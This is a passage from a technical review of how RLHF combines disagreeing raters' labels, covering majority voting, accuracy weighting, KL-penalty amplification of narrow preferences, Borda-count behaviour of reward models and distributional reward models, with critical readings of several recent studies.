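An accuracy of 70% gives a weight of 0.85. A perfect record would give an infinite weight, so suppose the developer caps accuracy at 99%, which gives a weight of 4.6. One majority vote now counts as much as five minority votes. On the items about length, the four dissenters' share of the total weight falls from 40% to 11%. The estimated probability that the long answer is correct is less than one in a billion, and repeating the steps doesn't change these results.

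The short answer is almost certainly correct if there is one correct answer and the raters' errors are independent. That near certainty doesn't mean that nearly everyone prefers the short answer. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to word meanings, with up to 25 labels per item, and obtained confident labels for most items, even for words on which trained raters had shown low agreement. This is encouraging if each use of a word has one meaning, but the calculation assumes that it does.

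In a more extreme case, the dissenters' votes can count against their own view. If the four people disagreed with the other six on every item, the method would estimate that they were always wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that, with only two options, someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right. The method would therefore treat each vote for the long answer as further evidence for the short one.

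Using the estimated accuracies to decide which raters to keep can do further damage. If a developer required 75% agreement with the combined labels, roughly the cutoff in OpenAI's hiring test, it would dismiss all four dissenters, who are at 70%, and the remaining six raters would agree on everything.

Some extensions of the method account for item difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one, GLAD, in which the chance that a rater labels an item correctly depends on the rater's ability multiplied by how easy the item is. Even an able rater does little better than chance on a very hard item, so dissenting on one lowers a rater's estimated ability less. This would reduce the penalty for the four people who like long answers, but GLAD would still treat the items about length as hard questions with one right answer.

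*NUTMEG* tests what happens when two groups of raters hold different views. The researchers simulated 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and gave each of 500 two-option items five labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related methods recovered the larger group's labels well throughout, but recovered the smaller group's labels less and less accurately as disagreement increased.

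This result is partly arithmetic, since a single label can't match both groups when they want opposite things. The researchers also used the simulation to test whether the methods could tell careful raters from careless ones. Estimates from MACE, a later relative of Dawid–Skene, had a correlation of 0.58 with how careful the simulated raters were. NUTMEG, which infers a separate label for each group, reached 0.81. The researchers warn that a developer using the older methods might mistake good raters for poor ones. The simulated data suit NUTMEG unusually well, because it is given each rater's group and each group shares a single view on every item. Even so, any developer who estimates raters' accuracy from their agreement runs this risk.

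### Discarding answers that most people accept

Choosing one winner can also remove answers that have majority support. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963, so someone could reasonably accept either year.

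The results come from 20 Malaysian participants. The researchers gathered recurring subjects, such as religion, language and work, from Malaysian online discussions, and a language model turned them into prompts. Language models also wrote three answers to each prompt. Three participants judged each answer as acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more of the three judges accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would discard at least one answer that most judges accepted. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations.

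Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each judge had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the actual 79%. The participants' written reasons suggest that they weren't choosing at random, but the 79% mostly reflects how often they found an answer acceptable. Under a stricter test, which required all three judges to accept an answer, 21.5% of prompts had more than one such answer, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

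Chua and colleagues also argue that picking a winner distorts which answers look popular. The answer in the third position had majority support on 73 prompts but won on only 14, while the first had majority support on 79 and won on 57. However, the leading answers tied on 44 prompts, so the win counts depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

The study didn't train a reward model. A reward model scores every answer, so it wouldn't necessarily discard the runners-up, and an answer that two of three judges accept could still score high. The experiment is better evidence about the labeling form, because forced choices don't show which raters would have accepted both answers. The four people who preferred the long necklace answer lose much less if they would also have accepted the short one.

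### Hateful or merely offensive?

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the effect of majority voting on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts in which three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on about half the posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%) had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels, so the raters agreed that the post was bad but not on how bad. For these posts, a majority vote keeps the label that two raters chose and discards the third rater's.

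The researchers take the concentration at this boundary as a sign that people draw the line between offense and hatred in different places. Raters also disagreed more often on posts whose majority label was "offensive" (68%) than on hateful posts (51%) or normal ones (36%). But "offensive" is the middle category, with a neighboring label on each side, so we would expect more disagreement there even if raters were only making small random errors.

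The words that raters highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. When two raters chose different labels for a borderline post, their highlights overlapped about as much as when they chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This makes it less likely that one of them overlooked something, but it doesn't show that either had a settled view. Someone unsure whether a slur makes a post hateful might highlight the same word tomorrow and choose the other label.

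Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three labels per post, they can't separate real differences in where people draw the line from noise. A 2–1 split may mean that one person misread the post. The data therefore don't fully support the title's claim about "minority values".

They also trained BERT, an older language model, on either the majority labels or soft labels. Both versions matched the majority label on about 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones. That drop is weak evidence about minority views, because a model that sided with the dissenting rater would be marked wrong. The majority of three people is also an unreliable standard on a contested post. If the full pool of raters splits 60/40, a majority vote of three raters picked at random will produce the less popular label 35% of the time.

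The models' confidence is more informative. The model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71% on boundary posts it got wrong, compared with 65% for the model trained on soft labels. A third model, which predicted individual raters' labels and averaged them, was even less confident but also less accurate. Majority labels don't show a model which posts are disputed, so we would expect some overconfidence.

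### Does the rule change how a model behaves?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for combining ratings. American and German participants rated the toxicity of 1,761 answers to prompts on gender-related subjects, with about three ratings per answer on a five-point scale. The researchers prepared the ratings in five ways and trained seven small and medium-sized language models on each version. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

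| How the researchers handled disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Took the mean and rounded it | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that majority voting and filtering suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment.

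The choice of rule clearly mattered, but the reason may have little to do with minorities. The rounded mean also hides dissenters, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating. This makes sense because three people choosing among five options will often all choose differently, and the researchers broke those ties at random. A mean uses all three ratings and reflects how far apart they are. More detailed ratings seem to help in general, since reducing the five-point scale to two options also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198, even with every rater's judgment included.

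Filtering for full agreement leaves much less training data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the filtered set probably contained only around 260 of the original 1,761. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of training examples.

Ali and colleagues measured toxicity, as scored by one AI judge, and didn't test whether the trained models' answers satisfied the minority raters. A model could become less toxic by following either the majority or the minority. The experiment gives developers a good practical reason not to take majority votes over three ratings on a five-point scale, but it doesn't show what happens to the minority view.

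### When is losing the minority a fault?

Whether the four raters who dissented about the necklace should have any influence depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne describes three roles for raters, as stand-ins for the developer, as sources of evidence and as people with authority, and the answer differs by role. Majority labels have some merit in each.

Coyne's example of raters standing in for the developer is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If OpenAI wants short answers and its instructions make that clear, the four dissenters have misapplied the instructions, and a majority vote corrects them. The developer could even overrule a unanimous panel. Coyne thinks companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, which supports using raters this way for matters of style. It also leaves the company clearly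 responsible for the product. This seems a sound case for majority labels. Still, a 6–4 split among trained stand-ins suggests that the instructions are unclear, so the developer should investigate before discarding the four votes.

The case for overruling a minority is just as good when raters provide evidence about a fact. If one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, votes for it are errors, and a soft label would only weaken the model's preference for the safe answer. Accuracy weighting may do better than a simple majority here. But both methods can fail when the minority knows something the majority doesn't. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in some social positions can sometimes recognize harms that outsiders miss. In the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree", Black raters were much more likely than White raters to see a safety problem. If they had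 recognized a real threat, a majority vote in a mostly White pool would produce the wrong label, and Dawid–Skene would give less weight to the raters who were right.

Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage of raters who gave each label for this purpose. The best defense of a majority label is that some questions about a community have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether most people find a word offensive, and a majority vote directly estimates that answer. But a developer who wants a model to avoid words that offend 40% of people, or even 10%, would need the percentage.

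When raters have authority, majority rule can be justified even if the majority is wrong. A model has to respond somehow when a user asks about a political controversy, and majority rule gives everyone on the panel an equal say without requiring either side to prove its case. Coyne recommends giving raters authority over such controversies, but the panel must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by its decisions. The case for majority rule is also weaker if the same people lose every time, and Coyne suggests that giving groups different weights may then be justified. Developers need rater IDs to find out whether this is happening, so even those who firmly believe in majority rule have a reason to keep every label.

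Raters often don't know which role they have. Coyne contrasts questions such as "Which best fits company policy?", "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" and whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all, and one person could judge the same answer differently under each. InstructGPT's raters were told to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters agree so little. If some of the ten necklace raters were guessing what the company wanted and others were reporting their own taste, a majority vote or a 60/40 soft label mixes answers to two different questions and doesn't clearly measure either.

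If a company removes raters who disagree with its staff, it can't claim that the majority of those who remain represents the public. Coyne warns that this claim would make raters seem responsible for decisions that the company made.

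## Does a reward model trained on every label represent the minority?

Suppose the developer trains a reward model on all ten labels for the necklace item, six for the short answer and four for the long one. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% preference for the short answer, so the scores preserve the split. But users see only the answers of a language model trained to score well, and with typical settings that model could write the long answer less than 2% of the time.

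### How 60/40 becomes 98/2

A language model trained only to earn the highest average score would always write the short answer, however small the gap. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make this point with raters who split 51 to 49. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, mainly to stop the language model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Training then tries to maximize:

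average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the weight given to this distance.

Say the starting model writes the short and the long answer equally often. Shifting probability toward the short answer raises the average score at a constant rate of 0.405. It also raises the penalty, slowly at first and then faster, at a rate of β times the logarithm of the odds in favor of the short answer. The best trade-off is where the two rates are equal:

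odds of the short answer = exp(0.405/β)

When β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model writes the short answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split. When β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it writes the short answer 98% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the probability that the trained model writes it is proportional to the answer's starting probability times p^(1/β). The paper puts the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The same formula holds for direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model. The table shows how often the trained model would write answer A, given even starting odds.

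| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The formula doesn't include the number of raters. More raters bring the estimated share closer to 60%, which only makes it more certain that the trained model will write the short answer about 98% of the time.

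Even with β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. If the starting model writes the short answer 10% of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to 14%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 87%. Xiao and colleagues stress this second source of bias. The penalty pulls the language model toward the starting model's behavior, even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

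These figures describe the end point of ideal training with two possible answers. Developers may stop earlier, as Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI does, though stopping early doesn't change the target. The effect of β also depends on its size relative to the score gaps, so the same β can be mild with one reward model and severe with another. Still, the prediction fits a 2023 study by Santurkar and others, cited by Xiao and colleagues, in which language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one designed to preserve the reward model's probabilities, the mismatch between those probabilities and the trained model's fell by about 30% for one model and 41% for another. That is good evidence that the usual penalty causes some of the loss, although most of the mismatch remained.

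One argument for letting the majority's answer dominate is that it satisfies more people on any one question. If 60% of users prefer a short answer and the model can't tell users apart, always writing the short answer gives 60% of them the kind they prefer. Writing it 60% of the time, to match the raters' split, lowers that to 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but gives the minority what they want 40% of the time instead of never. Slocum and colleagues also concede that if raters differ because of random error, favoring the majority cleans up the data, much as a majority vote does. They find the practice harder to defend for political opinions, or for difficult problems where a model gets several attempts and should try more than one approach.

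### The scores follow a voting rule

So far the score gap has reflected a vote between two answers. A reward model has to score many answers, and it learns from raters who want different things, without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions.

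They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it beats another answer picked at random. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so answers that won more often get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

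Borda count can favor an answer that does more harm than good. This happens when 60% of people value answer A at 1, the other 40% value it at −5, everyone values answer B at 0, and each person picks the answer they value more.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | −5 | 0 |
| Average | −1.4 | 0 |
| Share of votes | 60% | 40% |

The reward model scores A 0.405 higher than B, although B is better on average. Adding raters makes the ranking more certain but no fairer to the people who would lose five units.

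Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the example, if the 40% valued A at −0.1 instead of −5, the average value of A would be 0.56 and A would be the better choice, but every rater's vote would stay the same. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need other information, such as how strongly each rater feels.

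Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model learns to score this information lower, which makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the grant.

Adding a third answer can reverse the order in which a reward model ranks the first two. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one, and the long one to a rambling one. The other 40% prefer the long answer to the rambling one, and the rambling one to the short one. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The long answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the rambling one every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model will score the long answer highest,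 although 60% of raters prefer the short one. The minority's preference therefore sometimes wins. It wins here because the developer happened to include a rambling answer, not because of how many people want long answers or how much they care.

Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, the long answer's count would drop to 0.4 and the short one would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count generally gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. Few paid raters are likely to do so over the length of an answer, but an organized group judging political answers might.

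Borda count ranks answers by average benefit when raters vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Ordinary random error meets this condition, so the method works as intended when disagreement is noise. It can fail when one answer matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that a model that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, which is a reason not to treat average benefit as a perfect standard.

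In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but a reward model isn't given information about which question a rater was answering. Researchers tested the effect of this hidden context by giving three reward models pairs of answers to prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, and the one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. The third, trained on both sets, preferred it 25% of the time. Adding more labels in the same mixture would not show the third model which standard should apply to a dangerous request.

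### When raters waver over small differences

The example with A and B assumed that everyone always picks the answer they value more. If people choose less consistently when they care less, their votes carry some information about how much they care. Suppose each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. Those who value A at 1 and B at 0 now pick A 73% of the time, while those who value A at −5 pick B more than 99% of the time. A's share of the vote drops from 60% to 44%, and the reward model correctly prefers B. The inconsistency that makes individual labels unreliable helps the minority here, but only if there is enough of it. If everyone's choices depended twice as strongly on their values, A would win again with 53%.

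*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this model of wavering raters to calculate how bad the result can get. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any model could give its users to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half of what was possible. The benefit each person gets from each answer lies between 0 and 1. All raters have the same sharpness, s, which measures how reliably they pick the answer that benefits them more. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty on leaving the starting model.) At s = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but someone who values them at 0.6 and 0.4 does so only 73% of the time.

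If each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

The bound is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10. It is worse for sharper raters because their votes carry less information about how much they care. The bound holds as the number of raters goes to infinity, so hiring more people can't lower it. Letting each person make several comparisons doesn't lower it for standard RLHF either.

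Standard RLHF does not achieve the minimum distortion. With no limit on how far the model can move from the starting model, its distortion for large s is at least about s, roughly double the minimum. With such a limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s, and it can be unbounded if the developer does not choose the two answers in each pair independently. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

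These results describe the worst case, so they don't show how much users of any actual chatbot lose. They also cover only a single prompt and don't account for errors in applying what the reward model learned to new prompts. The comparison between methods is more useful to a developer, because it shows that some of the loss comes from the choice of RLHF and some would remain under any method that learns only from anonymous comparisons.

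The average benefit over all users can also be high while one group gets very little. Suppose half of users benefit only from short answers and half only from long ones. Any fixed mix gives an average benefit of 0.5, but choosing the length by each user's group gives everyone a benefit of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns a different mix of answers for users in different groups, from one comparison per rater. For every group at once, the method's distortion approaches the same minimum that Gölz and colleagues found for the population as a whole.

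Adding raters reduces a group's statistical error mainly when the new raters belong to that group. If 5% of a thousand raters come from one group, they provide about 50 useful comparisons for it. The guarantee also requires the developer to name the groups in advance, know who belongs to them both in training and in use, and have a fixed list of possible answers to one prompt. It further assumes that people's choices vary in the way the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Knowing the groups doesn't improve the worst case if they are unrelated to what people want. When nearly all of a group's members share a favorite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

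Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the benefit. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups, so it got about 93% of the benefit of its best fixed mix instead of 78%. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing answers to any prompt, so the test mainly checks that the mathematics works with real human tastes.

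### Agreed and contested pairs get similar scores

All this theory assumes that the reward model has learned how raters split on each item. Zhang and colleagues, who traced most contested pairs to differences in taste, tested this assumption. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in two ways, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every rater's label as a separate record. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher, measured on about 500 new pairs per dataset.

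| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Trained on majority labels, the MultiPref reward model was as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every label lowered its confidence by 12 to 14 points on both, so its confidence was still similar on the two. The HelpSteer2 models separated the two slightly better, by three or four points. Zhang and colleagues also trained HelpSteer2 models to predict the 1–5 scores that raters gave each answer. Even when trained on every label, such a model predicted scores that differed by an average of 0.69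 on the most sharply contested pairs and 0.68 on agreed ones.

The reward models trained on all labels seem to have learned that raters often disagree, but not which pairs they disagree about. Their prediction of 66% for contested pairs is not unreasonable, since a 60/40 or 70/30 split would give about that. The clearer failure is on the agreed pairs, where the prediction should be much higher than 67%. This reading differs slightly from Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that standard reward models favor one response when people disagree.

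This failure could come from the data rather than from reward models themselves. MultiPref has only four labels per pair, and in Kohli's experiment with sentence pairs, a model kept getting better at identifying contested items until it had about 20 to 50 labels on each. More labels per item might therefore help a reward model too, but Zhang and colleagues had no such data to test. They used one fairly small language model, and each row of the table is based on 69 to 298 pairs, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

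Even if keeping every label improved the reward model's predictions, the final stage of training could remove almost all of the gain. If the starting model favors neither answer and β is 0.1, a prediction of 80% leads to a language model that writes the preferred answer over 99.99% of the time, and a prediction of 66% leads to one that does so 99.9% of the time.

### Accuracy on the choices of outvoted raters

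A reward model's overall accuracy can hide how poorly it predicts the minority's choices. The ten raters from the previous section agree on 70 items out of 100 and split 6–4 over length on the other 30. A reward model that scores the majority's choice higher on every item matches those six raters 100% of the time and the other four 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 88%, and no single set of scores can do better. A developer who saw only that average couldn't tell whether the model missed 12% of every rater's choices or 30% of four raters' choices.

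In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) modeled how raters disagree on subjective tasks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites them as evidence that models systematically mispredict raters in the minority even when they predict the majority well. From the arithmetic above, we would expect this of any model that gives one answer for everyone. Fleisig and colleagues studied labels of subjective material rather than comparisons of chatbot answers, so their work supports the general pattern but can't show how large the gap is in preference data.

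*PEBS* (2026) measured how well one shared set of scores predicts the choices of people it has never seen. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others, where guessing would get 50%. A model about a fourteenth of the size was only about three points worse, so model size is probably not the main thing limiting accuracy. The 64% combines people with common and unusual tastes, and some of the 36% the model got wrong must be noise, given how differently some PRISM participants scored identical answers.

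*PAFO* (2026) finds that even personalized reward models, which adjust their scores to the individual user, can be less accurate for people with minority preferences. On one benchmark, accuracy for a user depended strongly on how widely other users shared that user's preferences. On another, accuracy was substantially lower for minority styles than for majority ones. The paper's explanation is that people with unusual preferences supply few training examples from which the model can learn their tastes. If this is right, adding raters at random would help the minority somewhat by increasing its number of labels, but recruiting more people who share its preferences would help much faster.

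*PAFO* also reports that giving the minority more weight in a single reward model tends to raise accuracy for the minority by lowering it for the majority. This tradeoff is unavoidable on items where the two groups have opposite preferences. If the four raters who like long answers count double, they outvote the other six by 8 to 6, and the reward model gets the larger group's preference wrong on all 30 items.

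Different people can be in the minority on different preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that one user may be outvoted on formality, level of detail and style all at once. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of these three preferences, and the preferences are independent. A model that always follows the majority would completely suit only the 22% of people who are in the majority on all three (0.6³). Another 6% would be in the minority on all three, and the remaining 72% would be in the majority on some and the minority on others.

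### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Researchers can also compare a finished reward model with public opinion, without knowing who labeled its training data. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven openly available reward models. The opinions came from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Elle had each reward model score every answer to a question and converted the scores into percentages, so that two answers scored 1 and 0 would become 73% and 27%. Elle then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close those percentages were to the answers of 60 overlapping demographic groups.

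How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, match scores with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement was highest for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05).

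The groups that reward models matched best included people from the American South, people with less formal education, those earning under $30,000 a year, and those who gave their political party as "Other". Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched worst. The largest groups of raters or citizens did not match best, as they should have if the models simply followed the largest group.

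One possible reason is that a reward model giving all the answers similar scores produces percentages close to an even split. These percentages will be closer to a group whose members disagree among themselves than to one that mostly gives the same answer. People who choose "Other" as their party may well be more divided than committed partisans, and that alone could put them near the top for every model. Elle's measure doesn't distinguish this effect from real agreement with the group's views.

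The audit also doesn't isolate the effect of combining labels, because the seven reward models differ in their training data and in the language models they started from. One of them, Ultra RM, comes from the project behind UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, so outvoting human raters in that dataset can't explain its leanings. The models are also early, and Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The similar rankings are a reason to look for a common cause, but that cause could as easily be the text all language models learn from as the way developers combine votes.

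Elle also told the reward models which group to represent, for example by adding that the person answering was born female. This made little difference, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. A reward model that had learned each group's preferences separately should have responded more to the instruction.

More recent work supports the idea that part of the bias predates the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each model score its entire vocabulary as possible answers. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and models built on Gemma to words about relationships, such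 as "friends". In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the highest-scoring answer was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version.

The raters can't explain a difference between two reward models that learned from the same labels. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of data. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't reliably remove values the reward model started with. But one-word answers are an artificial test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may matter little when the model scores two explanations of a tax form.

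*EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that reward models given no information about the user consistently preferred answers that expressed secular and self-expressive values. The 21 language models tested in the Community Alignment study leaned the same way. If a language model and a reward model already share this preference, training the language model on the reward model's scores is unlikely to bring back the traditional answers that many people wanted.

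Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a general benchmark, but that score is a poor guide to the model's social leanings. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models, 24 of which had published scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark. Models with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but worse at avoiding those about gender (−0.37). Among the five models studied most closely, the leading ones avoided racial and religious stereotypes but favored those about gender and occupation. These opposite tendencies partly cancelled out in the overall bias score, so a score near zero could be mistaken for neutrality.

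A model can avoid stereotypes about a group without agreeing with its members, so this is indirect evidence about minority raters. The study also shows that the results of auditing a reward model with survey questions can depend heavily on the prompt. On one set of everyday moral judgments, the highest-ranked of the five models chose the right option 39% of the time when the prompt was a fixed, neutral question, and 99.6% of the time when the prompt stated what kind of answer to give. Elle used a single format for the main results, after a check on one survey question showed no major sensitivity to wording. A firmer test would compare the reward model's scores with choices that members of each group had made between full-length answers, and report accuracy separately for each group.

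## Which methods keep minority judgments usable, and how well do they work?

A reward model with a single score per answer can't match both the six raters who prefer the short necklace answer and the four who prefer the long one. Some alternatives predict how widely opinions of an answer vary, some predict what a particular person or group would choose, and others train several reward models that score answers differently. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from small models, simulated raters or tasks other than preference labeling.

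### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, every answer has a mean score μ and a spread σ, which is the standard deviation of a bell curve. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / sqrt(σ_A² + σ_B²))

The function Φ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. Suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of raters will choose A. If both are 3, it predicts 59%. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A second version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of scores, so it can represent two camps of raters with nobody in between.

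The spread in each answer's predicted scores can show that a dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues split the variation in predicted scores into differences between answers and spread within each answer. In Anthropic's data, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation with only the helpfulness labels, 77% with only the harmlessness labels, and 53% with both.

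A developer can also use the spread to make a model more cautious, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range instead of at the mean. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing harm, the fixed-score version with cautious scoring scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with the ordinary model's 68%. Without cautious scoring, the fixed-score version scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, so predicting the spread helped only when the scoring used it.

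This kind of cautious scoring protects people from answers they would strongly object to, but it doesn't give a minority the answers it wants. If 40% of people love a religious answer to a question about grief and 60% dislike it, its ratings will vary widely and include many low ones, so cautious scoring would make it even less likely to appear.

Zhang and colleagues changed the training so that their model learns from the full split of labels on each pair, including ties and strength of preference. A difference of less than 0.5 between two scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They also took into account that a rater who likes one answer will probably like a similar one.

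They tested whether reward models could tell sharply contested pairs from agreed ones, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. "Accuracy" in the table is how often the model correctly predicted a rater's choice.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
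|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.458 | 68% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 65% | 0.438 | 68% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 53% | 0.549 | 57% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' training | 66% | 0.615 | 68% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for scores 1–5 | not tested | not tested | 66% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model's AUROC was about 0.16 higher than the best Bradley–Terry model's on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the Bradley–Terry models did no better than chance at this task, and an AUROC of 0.615 means the new model still puts the two pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that predicting disagreement is cheaper than collecting several labels on every pair. With an AUROC this low, the predictions could help a developer decide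 where to collect more labels, but they can't replace them.

### Fixing the size of the spread

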